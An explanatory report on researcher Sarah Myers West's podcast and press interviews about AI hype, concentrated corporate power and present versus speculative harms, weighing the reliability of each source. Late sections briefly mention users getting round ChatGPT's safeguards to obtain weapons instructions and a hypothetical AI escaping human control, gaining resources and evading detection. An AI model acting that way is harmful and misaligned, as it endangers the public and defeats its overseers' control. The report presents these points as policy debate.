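# Sarah Myers West's podcast appearances and press interviews on AI power

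## Who is Sarah Myers West, and what record of interviews is there?

Sarah Myers West is a researcher who studies the political and economic power of technology companies. She and Amba Kak direct the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York. Since 2023, podcast hosts, broadcasters and reporters have often asked her about artificial intelligence, and she repeatedly makes three claims. The first is that AI hype, meaning claims about the technology that go beyond the evidence, benefits the companies that already dominate the industry. The second is that harms people suffer today deserve attention before speculative ones, such as human extinction caused by AI. The third is that power is concentrated in a few companies that control AI's key inputs, markets and policy, and that this requires structural remedies, such as antitrust action, that change who holds power in a market.

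West came to the subject through the history of communication, earning her doctorate in 2018 at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School with a dissertation on the cultural history and politics of encryption since the 1960s. By June 2020, she was a postdoctoral researcher at AI Now, working on gender, diversity and inclusion in technology communities, according to AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2020).

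In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, hired West, Kak and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of progressive advocacy groups, reports that the three joined the agency's Office of Policy Planning and worked in an informal AI strategy group, which later disbanded. West was senior adviser on AI, a title reporters still use to introduce her. The role explains why some of them ask her what regulators can do under existing law.

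She returned to AI Now as managing director and later became co-executive director. Tech Policy Press' contributor biography, *Sarah Myers West*, also lists research posts at Northeastern University and at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab. Her book, *Tracing Code*, covers the origins of commercial surveillance and "data capitalism", roughly an economy in which companies profit from collecting data about people. The University of California Press is to publish it, but hosts called it forthcoming in 2023 and the biography still does, so listeners cannot yet check her historical remarks against it. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records her June 2026 testimony on the risks the AI industry poses to the US economy.

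### The reports behind the interviews

West gave many of these interviews to present a report. She told Alix Dunn, host of the weekly technology and politics podcast Computer Says Maybe, that AI Now has published surveys of the field since 2017.

Kak and West published *Confronting Tech Power* on 11 April 2023, when most of the attention was on OpenAI because it had recently released ChatGPT. They argued that AI like ChatGPT depends on the large technology companies, whose dominance rests on three advantages. This Machine Kills' *The Triforce of Corporate Power in AI* (2023) lists these as data, computing power and geopolitics. West later told Dunn that people would have to deal with this concentration of power to achieve their goals for AI policy, whatever those were.

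The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) extended the argument from markets to politics. It argued that technology companies now use AI to justify remaking government, work and energy supply, and that this does damage whether or not the technology works well. It disputed four ideas that make this course look inevitable: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as humans, is about to arrive; that the industry is too big to fail; that America must win an arms race with China; and that regulation hinders innovation. It also called the AI boom a bubble and argued that incumbents such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta stand to gain even if it bursts.

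Kak told Dunn that the reports had moved over the years from an implicit argument to an explicit and "much more opinionated" one. This matters to anyone who uses the interviews, because West has research and regulatory experience but is also arguing for a position, as she and Kak openly acknowledge.

### The appearances

West's appearances cluster around events. She appeared for 76 minutes on This Machine Kills, a podcast by Jathan Sadowski and Edward Ongweso Jr., in the month that *Confronting Tech Power* came out. Later that year she talked about Congress and the technology executives on the Los Angeles radio station KPCC, and about "open source" AI on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, where the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna criticise documents they regard as hype. TechCrunch, a technology news site, published a written interview with her in May 2024, which Best of AI's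 *Women in AI* (2024) summarises.

July 2025 was the busiest month. *Artificial Power* was new, and on 23 July the White House published President Trump's AI Action Plan, 28 pages of proposals on procurement, research, data centres and energy. That day Justin Hendrix recorded a discussion with West and two other critics of the plan at his Brooklyn office. West was also campaigning that month, and she explained in the discussion that AI Now had helped bring more than 100 organisations together behind a rival "People's AI Action Plan" (Hendrix, 2025, *Considering Trump’s AI Plan and the Future It Portends*). A week later she and Kak appeared on TechCrunch's podcast Equity, in the episode *Who really benefits from the AI boom?* (TechCrunch, 2025).

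Myers West reached a wider audience in 2026. She appeared on a podcast from the left-wing magazine The Nation, *Down With the AI Overlords* (2026), and then in USA Today, Forbes, Al Jazeera and on the public-affairs channel C-SPAN. Most of these dates come from press lists that the AI Now Institute keeps, and the C-SPAN date is in the institute's *Press*.

AI Now Institute's *Making money from AI* reports that West told Madhumita Murgia of the Financial Times that AI start-ups have not lived up to the hype. The show notes for that episode, Financial Times' *Making money from AI* (2025), name six other guests but not her. The two accounts are compatible, since show notes often omit people who speak briefly. The episode lasts 24 minutes, so her part in it is probably small.

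| Date | Outlet | Format | Occasion or topic | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Radical AI | Podcast | Racism and sexism in AI technology | Yes, on the show's site |
| 28 April 2023 | This Machine Kills | Podcast, 76 minutes | *Confronting Tech Power* | None found |
| 15 September 2023 | KPCC, AirTalk | Radio, with Brian Ray | Technology executives' meeting with Congress | None found |
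| November 2023 | Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 | Podcast, with Andreas Liesenfeld | "Open source" AI | Yes |
| 25 May 2024 | TechCrunch, Women in AI | Written interview | Series of profiles | Published as text |
| 11 February 2025 | Financial Times, Tech Tonic | Podcast, several guests | AI business models | Yes, on FT.com |
| July 2025 | Computer Says Maybe | Podcast, with Amba Kak | *Artificial Power* | Yes, machine-made |
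| Summer 2025 | This Machine Kills | Podcast | Second appearance on the show | None found |
| 24 July 2025 | Tech Policy Press (Hendrix) | Podcast, with Maia Woluchem and Ryan Gerety | Trump's AI Action Plan | Yes |
| 30 July 2025 | TechCrunch, Equity | Podcast, 30 minutes, with Amba Kak | *Artificial Power* and the Action Plan | None found |
| August 2025 | Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 | Podcast | Second appearance on the show | Likely; the show usually posts one |
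| 12 November 2025 | Tech Policy Press | Podcast, with Ryan Cummings and Brian Merchant | A possible AI bubble | Likely; the outlet usually posts one |
| 12 May 2026 | The Nation, Fighting Fascism | Podcast | Concentration of power | None found |
| 27 July 2026 | USA Today, The Excerpt | Podcast | Regulation and innovation | None found |
| 16 September 2026 | Forbes | Interview with Maggie McGrath | Companies' responsibilities, politicians' task | None found |
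| 19 September 2026 | Al Jazeera, The Listening Post | Television | Stories of an AI apocalypse | None found |
| 8 October 2026 | C-SPAN, Washington Journal | Television, with Jennifer Huddleston | How to regulate AI | None found |

### How far to trust each kind of source

A long transcript is the best evidence of what West thinks because it preserves the steps of her argument, which a short quotation can leave out. For example, Defense One, a defence news site, printed her remark that the Action Plan "amounts to a workaround", one of several July 2025 quotations that the AI Now Institute collected. She meant a way round the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the state moratorium, a proposal to bar US states from regulating AI for ten years.

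She told Hendrix that, under the workaround, federal agencies would consider a state's AI laws, and how actively its attorney general enforced them, before giving it money. The plan did not clearly limit this to AI funding. States already losing federal funding would find the threat hard to ignore, and she feared that Congress would take up the moratorium again in the autumn.

Later in the same conversation, Hendrix suggested that the government now seemed to exist to help technology firms reach their goals. West agreed and added that the change had begun under President Biden. In press quotations that week, she described the plan as a Silicon Valley wish list written by and for billionaires. Someone who had read only those quotations could easily think her complaint was partisan.

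Names and figures from a podcast need a second source, because transcripts contain errors and people speak more loosely than they write. The Computer Says Maybe transcript gives the name of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as "Dario Modi", and it often breaks sentences in the wrong place. West told Hendrix that the Pentagon had given four AI developers "grants", while an NBC News report that had quoted her a day earlier was about contracts worth $200 million.

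The more serious risk is crediting West with somebody else's words. She shares several of the conversations with Kak or with Kate Brennan, AI Now's senior director, and the three agree on so much that their statements are easy to confuse. On Dunn's podcast, Kak observes that AI is "being used on us" and not only by us. *Artificial Power* also contains the phrase, and the news site Ars Technica attributed a version of it to both women in July 2025, so it belongs to the institute more than to either of them. Kak also gives the episode's fullest answer to an obvious difficulty in AI Now's position, which is how a technology can be overrated and still lead to layoffs. She says employers lay workers off without waiting to see whether it performs. West may well agree, but she did not make the argument there.

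The AI Now Institute's press lists also include items that quote West's colleagues and are not interviews with her. On one list, Politico quoted Jai Vipra in October 2023, and on another, it quoted Brennan in February 2025.

A press quotation provides much less evidence, because it is only one or two sentences that a reporter chose, usually to fill a particular place in a story. AI Now then picks one passage from each article for its lists, so the quotations there have been selected twice. Some quotations did not come from a conversation. In October 2023, according to the AI Now Institute, West texted NBC News her reaction to President Biden's executive order on AI, which makes the quotation closer to a short press release. Outlets also sometimes reuse a remark. In June 2023, Vanity Fair reprinted what she had told The New York Times about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

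Readers can also mistake a reporter's paraphrase for West's own words. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI risks concentrating Big Tech’s power. Here’s how to stop it* excerpts an MIT Technology Review article that describes Big Tech as having a "chokehold" on AI. That word appears outside the quotation marks, so it is the reporter's. West says more mildly that a couple of firms "are poised to consolidate power".

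Short quotations also lose their context. In August 2026 CNBC quoted West saying that if AI takes off as the heads of AI companies predict, the effect on the economy and on people's jobs will be significant. The AI Now Institute lists the sentence without the surrounding text. In it, West says only what would follow if the predictions came true, not how likely she thinks they are. Someone reading quickly could think that West, a long-standing critic of those predictions, had come to accept them.

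Episode descriptions are even weaker evidence of what guests said, because producers write them to attract listeners, but they are good evidence for the date, the guests and the subject. "Triforce", in the title of the 2023 This Machine Kills episode, is a video-game reference that introduces the hosts' summary of the report, and it should not be quoted as West's term. The blurb for Equity advertises a discussion of the gap between AGI hype and real-world harms but does not include what either guest said about it.

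Most of the podcast hosts share West's outlook. Dunn told her guests that she thought them "100% right about basically everything". When she asked whether AI Now had got anything wrong, West said she would love to be wrong, then talked about the industry's growing power without naming a mistake, and Dunn did not press her. The Nation introduced its episode as a rant about AI by someone better informed than the hosts. Hendrix put an opposing reading of the plan's provisions on "woke AI" to Gerety, but he hardly challenged West. Merchant, one of the two other guests on the November 2025 panel about the AI bubble at Hendrix's outlet, was a journalist in residence at West's institute, according to AI Now Institute's *What are the implications if the AI boom turns to bust?*

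The podcasts are good evidence of West's views because their friendly hosts give her time to explain them, but they don't show how well those views stand up to challenge. C-SPAN paired her with a likely opponent, Jennifer Huddleston, who has worked on technology policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation. Without a transcript to hand, this report can give the date and topic of that exchange but not West's answers.

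## Whom does she say AI hype serves?

West argues that AI hype serves the large incumbent technology companies, which gain when investors, officials and voters believe certain things about AI. She says the companies gain long before anyone finds out whether those things are true. She explained this most fully in 2025 on Computer Says Maybe, where she went through the ideas that *Artificial Power* disputes, including AGI, "too big to fail" and the arms race with China.

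### How belief turns into money

West describes an AGI narrative in which nobody need worry much about climate change or cancer, because a capable enough AI system will deal with both. Her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026), which she gave to the Senate Banking Committee in June, adds that the companies say infrastructure is the main thing holding back AGI. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to see data centres as a kind of medical research and to accept their cost. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. West argued that spending on this scale draws capital away from manufacturing and other research.

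Her example on the podcast was weaker. She complained that money was going into "a single grand model" while the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, lost funding. But the government funds the institutes and private investors pay for most data centres, so cutting the institutes' budget does not pay for data centres.

West also thinks the AGI narrative flatters the people who tell it. According to the AI Now Institute, she told Reuters in May 2026 that billionaire executives' claims that only they can be trusted with AI reminded her of "manifest-destiny language". Manifest destiny was the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to spread across North America.

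"Too big to fail" is a banking term for a bank whose collapse would hurt so many people that the government would have to rescue it. West uses it for the idea that everyone now depends too much on the AI industry to change its course. Kak added on the podcast that this dependence is a result of the industry's enormous spending and "also the point of it".

The testimony shows how the dependence could grow. Companies borrow to build, and ordinary savers end up holding some of the risk. For example, the state pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a fund run by Blue Owl, an investment firm that has lent money for Meta's data centres in Louisiana. The more savers stand to lose, the harder it is for a government to let the companies fail. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called for a federal "backstop", meaning a guarantee at taxpayers' expense. Altman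 distanced himself from the idea after a backlash.

West told the senators that the companies are quietly getting much of this help anyway. She cited federal land for data centres and federal backing for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. She called this a bailout "arguably already underway". Subsidy would be a better word, because Microsoft can pay its debts and a bailout rescues a company that cannot.

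West's own testimony makes it harder to believe Kak's summary on the podcast that "the house always wins", whether AI succeeds or not. OpenAI has promised to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft, and if its revenue falls short, those companies will not get their money. Meta's shares fell 6% when it announced its spending plans. Hype can evidently lead incumbents to take risks that hurt them. Chipmakers gain most clearly, because their customers pay for chips when they build the data centres, whether or not AI later becomes profitable.

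The arms race argument is the one that most directly helps companies avoid regulation. If China will win unless American companies move fast, then any law that slows them down seems to help China. West said that companies had long used the argument against regulation and now also use it to justify public funding. When West prompted her, Ryan Gerety, who directs the Athena Coalition, gave Hendrix a local example from Virginia, where the Defense Department had intervened over bills that would have made data centres' energy use more transparent. People there had only wanted to know how much electricity a large local industry used.

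West also talks about "AI sized" solutions, her term for what happens when people redescribe an old social problem until AI looks like the natural answer. For example, a school with too few teachers needs to hire more, but if someone describes the problem as a lack of personal tutoring, a chatbot seems to fit. West said this pushes aside people who know the field. She was especially worried about language models advising doctors or filling in paperwork for nuclear facilities, because the models sometimes make things up convincingly.

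Kak traced the phrase to Matt Clifford, a British technology entrepreneur. As she remembered it, he had posted that AI was not everywhere yet only because people needed to find more "AI-shaped holes" to fill. She took this as an admission, but it could also be an ordinary remark about a new tool, since people had to find uses for electric motors too. A solution is merely "AI-sized" if it works no better than the alternative, which has to be judged case by case.

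### Does the arms race argument return on cue?

West told Hendrix that technology executives bring the argument back whenever Congress is close to regulating the industry. Her examples were a package of antitrust bills "several years ago" and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems. She then described a newer version of the argument, for public investment as well as light regulation. She said it appeared at "the very moment" that the venture capital firm Sequoia and the bank Goldman Sachs published reports warning of a possible AI bubble. That was also when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, began marketing "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should have its own AI capacity.

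West gave no exact dates, and the record supports her only in part. The antitrust bills match her account. The House Judiciary Committee approved them in June 2021, and that September twelve former national security officials urged House leaders to hold them back, warning that the bills could hand the lead in technology to China. The Algorithmic Accountability Act is a poor example because Congress was not close to passing it. Its sponsors introduced it in 2019, 2022 and 2023, but it never got out of committee.

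The claim about Sequoia and Goldman Sachs has a bigger problem with timing. Both published their best-known warnings in June 2024, when Sequoia's David Cahn asked where $600 billion of AI revenue would come from and Goldman asked whether companies were spending too much for too little benefit. But Huang was already telling governments that they needed sovereign AI at a summit in Dubai in February 2024, so he cannot have been responding to those reports. Cahn had asked a smaller version of his question in September 2023, which makes the order right for Sequoia but not for Goldman. The dates show little more than that Nvidia's campaign and the investors' doubts overlapped.

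Better timing would not have settled the matter either, because companies lobby hardest when a law is near, so all their arguments, good and bad, tend to appear then. West concluded that the arms race is a "self-serving PR tactic". The timing is some evidence of the companies' motives, but not of whether a given law would help China, which she did not examine.

She made a more concrete complaint about *Infrastructure is Destiny*, OpenAI's paper making the economic case for data centres. She told Hendrix that when she checked the footnotes, the links tended to be broken or led to a paper that was not on the public internet and relied on consultants' numbers. This is a fair objection to a document meant to persuade governments, because outsiders can't test the figures, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong. West went further and said that the promised benefits to communities would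 probably not appear. Gerety more cautiously said that a finished data centre might employ only 20 people, but that building it creates jobs and it brings in tax revenue, both of which many local officials badly need.

### Has AI fallen short of the hype?

In February 2025, West told the Financial Times podcast that AI start-ups had not lived up to the hype. According to the AI Now Institute, she added that this undercut the case for the huge investments Big Tech wanted. The episode was about whether generative AI had a "killer app", a use so valuable that people adopt the technology just for that. The Financial Times page for the episode links to an article about AI coding tools, whose makers had raised almost $1 billion and were claiming that the tools were the killer app.

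Her statement is now out of date as a description of the technology. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and by late 2026 they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Customers are also paying for AI. On a 2026 episode of FT Tech Tonic, the Financial Times reporter Christina Criddle said that one company, which appears from context to be Anthropic, had revenue of about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and close to $10 billion in 2025.

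West has partly adjusted her position. She told the senators in June 2026 that AI companies' revenues were "quickly growing", but that they were subsidising the cost of their models. She also cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry needs $2 trillion in new revenue by 2030 to pay for its expansion. In 2026 she mostly doubts that AI can make enough money to justify what companies are spending on it. Revenue growth alone can't resolve that doubt, which is much narrower than doubting that the products do what their makers promise.

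On Computer Says Maybe she made a stronger claim about productivity, saying there was insufficient validation "that anybody gets more productive" with AI. This was too sweeping even in 2025. Two years earlier the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had found that customer-support staff at one company resolved about 14% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. A result from one company doesn't establish gains across the economy, though, and her claim would have been easier to defend if she had said that nobody had yet shown large gains across whole firms or industries.

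The evidence in her testimony bears on that more modest version. In a Bain survey from June 2026, nearly 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by significantly less than they expected. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, and its chief operating officer said the expense was getting harder to justify because it was not producing useful features for customers. Both are signs of disappointment, but neither measures productivity, which is output per hour of work. A company can save less than it planned and still produce more. Uber's experience also shows that its staff found many uses for AI, whatever the company got in return.

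None of this refutes her claim about who benefits, which doesn't depend on AI failing. OpenAI can succeed and still pay Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon hundreds of billions of dollars for computing. If the technology keeps improving, the owners of chips and data centres will probably gain even more. West seems to have seen this, because she warns in her testimony of harm "especially if things go exactly as the industry intends".

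Still, if the forecasts for AI turn out roughly right, the spending will look like foresight rather than waste, and she will have to show that too few people share in the gains. There is also some evidence that AI's success spreads power. OpenAI was a start-up that depended on Microsoft, and its deal with the chipmaker AMD allows it to take a 10% stake in that company.

### Doubting AI while warning about jobs

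Kak told Computer Says Maybe that policymakers kept asking how AI could do less than its makers promise and still put many people out of work, and that she and West had been working through this tension for weeks. She answered that employers don't wait for results before they cut jobs, and that AI then becomes "a smoke screen". She said people should resist the idea that mass unemployment is inevitable, but should believe executives who say they are heading towards it.

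Kak's reply covers two different situations. Some employers may cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work. In that case hype causes people to lose their jobs, at least until the employer discovers its mistake. Other employers may want to cut jobs for ordinary reasons, such as falling sales, and blame AI because it sounds better. Those workers would have lost their jobs without the hype.

West made a version of the argument herself in June 2026, when she told the senators that companies have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs because it lets them present cutbacks as the result of investment in technology. She then cited 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025, about 5% of that year's job losses. The incentive she described makes that figure less reliable as evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

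Others share her suspicion. Inskeep (2026), in *Computer scientist on why he believes mass layoffs due to AI*, interviewed Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who called AI a "convenient excuse". The Star's *Is AI replacing tech workers or providing an excuse for job cuts?* (2026) described executives as quick to credit AI for layoffs even when other factors may be involved. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, reported that the Yale Budget Lab had found no sign of AI in job market data, which raised the question of "AI-washing". Amazon doesn't fit this theory well, because it attributed its latest layoffs to cutting bureaucracy, while other people suspected AI was the cause.

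The best evidence that AI is affecting jobs concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP and found no widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, they estimated that employment was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gap was still widening in mid-2026. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and thinks AI may be part of the cause.

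Economists have not agreed on what this means. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that Eckhardt and Goldschlag found unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, Herrera (2026) wrote in August that no one could agree whether AI was taking jobs.

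If AI is causing the gap for young workers, Kak's smoke screen argument explains little of it. A company that wants an excuse for layoffs has no special reason to target 22-year-olds in exposed occupations, and it doesn't need an excuse to hire fewer graduates. SIEPR suggests a simpler explanation, that junior jobs often consist of routine research, analysis and writing that AI can now largely do. That would support West's warning about jobs, but only because AI works better than she said it did in 2025.

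In August 2026, West told CNBC what would follow if AI took off as the heads of AI companies predict, but she gave no view on whether AI was already putting people out of work. A year earlier, she had called much of what such executives say "fluff". She went on to tell CNBC that many members of the public do not want to see the executives' vision carried out, and that the industry would be "tremendously misguided" to treat their objections as a PR problem. AI Now Institute's *Tech backlash reaches fever pitch* also quotes these later comments.

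## Why does she put present harms before speculative risks?

West distrusts technology executives' warnings about AI as much as their promises. Her best-known remarks on the subject are from May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", as CBS News reported. According to Courthouse News, he asked for a new federal agency to license AI models and test their safety. Two weeks later Altman and the heads of other leading AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the first signatories.

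West responded to Altman in two outlets in the week of the hearing. She told The Verge that people in the AI industry "position accountability right out into the future", usually by talking about AGI. The reporter found an example in Altman's testimony, where he said that licences were not meant for what today's models can do. In the New York Times article *OpenAI's Sam Altman Urges A.I. Regulation in Senate Hearing* (Kang, 2023), West said it was "such an irony" to hear concern from people who were "rapidly releasing into commercial use the system responsible for those very harms". In the AI Now Institute's extract from the article, she also wants limits on police use of AI and on biometric data, such as face scans.

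Both remarks came before the extinction statement, so they are about the hearing. The Verge reprinted the first on 24 May in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, this time applying it to "people like Altman". The second article also attributes a list of present harms to West: faulty predictive policing, racially biased facial recognition and misinformation. The list is not in quotation marks, so the wording is the reporter's.

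West combines three arguments in these quotations. She thinks that there is better evidence for known harms, that talk of future risk distracts from those harms, and that companies use such talk to shape the rules. Each could be true without the others. For instance, executives might talk about extinction for selfish reasons and still be right about the danger.

### Better evidence

The simplest argument is that present harms are well documented, while there is no comparable record for extinction from AI. Researchers have repeatedly shown that facial recognition is less accurate on Black faces, and US police have wrongly arrested people because of it.

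West and Kak extended this argument in *Artificial Power*, in a section on "consulting the record". West told Computer Says Maybe that everybody kept calling AI too new for its effects to be known, so the institute looked at the effects it was already having. She cited errors in medical and nuclear uses, and said AI also leaves workplaces "more surveilled" and more tightly controlled by bosses. She added that it devalues work, which gives employers an excuse to pay less. In her view, the industry treats all this as speculative "and yet somehow still inevitable".

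Kak added that evidence had become "kind of a trap". Policymakers said it was too early to act on a new technology, even though researchers who had studied AI for a decade already had extensive findings. She had earlier worked with other organisations on a "shadow report" responding to Senator Chuck Schumer's roadmap for AI policy, because they correctly expected the roadmap to delay any real action.

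West's examples include both present and predicted harms. Employers already surveil workers and pay them poorly. But on the podcast, she described the medical and nuclear uses as ones that people were "talking about", so in those cases she was predicting harm from a known flaw. People who fear catastrophe reason in much the same way, but they predict further ahead.

The nuclear example has since become less hypothetical. In December 2025 Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, told 404 Media that slides from the Department of Energy showed a strategy to use generative AI for nuclear licensing. The AI Now Institute quotes her as saying that the plans included "the elimination of human intervention". These are still only plans, but few people would want a nuclear regulator to wait for an accident before acting.

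West's argument about present harms also includes an environmental figure. When she was managing director of the AI Now Institute, she said in an article the institute excerpts that putting large language models into search engines would "cost five times as much environmentally as standard search". She did not say whether she meant electricity, water or carbon. Newer figures for electricity don't support her claim. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, compared with the 0.3 watt-hours it had reported for an ordinary search in 2009.

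That comparison is rough. Search has probably become more efficient since 2009, Google's figure for Gemini leaves out the energy for training, and a search engine that writes an AI answer still has to run the search. Even so, the "five times" figure is too doubtful to repeat as a current fact. Total consumption is better evidence for her concern. The same article cites an estimate that some new AI servers could soon use more than 85 terawatt-hours a year, more than some small nations use. Using less energy per answer won't reduce the total if people ask for many more answers.

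### Distraction

West made the distraction argument most plainly in an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, while Schumer was working on AI policy in the Senate. She said "fear-mongering about future AI harms can distract" from what governments could do now, and cited local bans on facial recognition as rules that had worked. She put it more strongly to the journalist Garrison Lovely for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), his essay in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, calling talk of existential risk "a play to take all the air out of the room".

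The May 2023 hearing only partly supports her. According to The Verge, nobody mentioned AI-driven surveillance, and facial recognition came up once in passing. But Courthouse News reported that senators asked Altman about intellectual property, military uses and election misinformation. None of those depends on AGI, and misinformation is on West's own list.

In an experiment published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. But West was mostly talking about Congress, where committees have limited time, and the experiment is weaker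 evidence about that.

Other writers took up the argument after a new round of warnings in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI in war. Ignoring present harms could be most dangerous in war. In March 2026 NBC News reported that the US military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran. Khlaaf told the reporters that, given how inaccurate the models are, speed was "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting".

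### Who shapes the rules

West was suspicious of Altman's licences from the start. She told The Verge that they could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies got a licence, carried on as before and faced no real liability when their systems went wrong.

Her best evidence was President Biden's executive order on AI that October. It required companies to share safety test results, but only for models that were probably larger than any they had trained so far. West told Lovely that such thresholds were a "massive carveout", a fair description, since the rule left every product on the market alone. Markus Anderljung, a governance researcher, gave Lovely a more innocent explanation. He wanted some regulation of current models too, but thought regulating systems that did not exist yet was much easier politically.

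West made a similar-sounding complaint in this period about a different idea, that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she called this "a convenient narrative" that moves accountability from elected officials to the industry, and said executives such as Google's Eric Schmidt were encouraging it.

In 2023 Altman's "number one" recommendation was a licensing agency, but two years later he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Fortune (2025) noted that safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023, was absent from his later testimony. The reversal makes his original plea look tactical. It also suggests that companies don't need to talk about extinction to avoid regulation, since Altman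 openly opposed a licensing rule without doing so.

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that fear of extinction was "a very anti-industry belief". She argued that if companies are building something that will kill everyone, the law should restrict them very stringently. The researcher Deborah Raji made a more careful version of West's point. She said that if technology companies have to be the bad guy, they would prefer the harm to be "abstract and long-term". Lovely found this far more plausible than a plot to advertise products as deadly. Raji's version supports most of West's argument because it explains what executives choose to emphasise without supposing that they invented the danger.

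It doesn't explain people who give something up to issue a warning. Hinton left a senior job at Google to speak freely. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon accuses companies of releasing or building what they say they fear, much as West did in 2023 when she spoke of "irony", but he thinks the fear is justified.

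### Anthropic's pledge

In February 2026 West had to discuss a promise from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, that makes sense only if fears about speculative risks have some basis. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

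Anthropic replaced this on 24 February 2026. Purnell reported in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that the company would no longer delay dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and told TIME that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

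The next day the radio programme Marketplace quoted West on Anthropic's old policy. Under that policy, she said, the company would stop building its tools if it believed that their capabilities "outstrip their ability to control them". In the passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she describes the pledge without saying that it was a good one or that Anthropic was wrong to weaken it.

People can hold a company to a promise without sharing its reasons, but anyone who thinks the public lost something when Anthropic weakened the pledge must think that a model could become too capable to control, which is a good part of the safety case. Khlaaf avoids this by denying that much was lost. She told CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, that Anthropic's policy had focused too much on catastrophe from the beginning and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In the AI Now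 Institute's extract, she says the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

West had already moved some way towards the safety camp on one practical point, testing models before release. In October 2025 NBC News found that people could get round ChatGPT's safeguards and obtain instructions for making weapons. West told the reporters that this showed the need for "robust pre-deployment testing" before models "cause substantial harm to the public". People who worry about catastrophe want such testing for the same reason.

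### When a harm cannot be reversed

People who fear an AI catastrophe dislike the word "speculative" and don't think they are competing with West. Several told Lovely that AI can cause harm now and end the world later. Sam Bowman, who signed the extinction statement, has also worked on reducing algorithmic bias. People with this view often compare the problem to climate change, where few say worrying about long-term warming distracts from oil spills.

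People who worry about speculative risks argue mainly that the harm might be irreversible. A very capable system could be dangerous without hating anyone if people got in the way of its goal, as an anthill gets in the way of a hydroelectric dam in Stephen Hawking's comparison. If people lost control of such a system, they might never get it back. A city can ban facial recognition after the first wrongful arrests, but a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

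Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Daniel Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) replied that such a number has no empirical basis. Castro pointed out that extinction requires an AI system to acquire hostile aims, gain resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. He is right about the number, but a lack of data is no reason to assume that the true figure is tiny. Castro uses the argument to oppose a slowdown, so West's appeal to evidence can serve people who want less regulation than she does.

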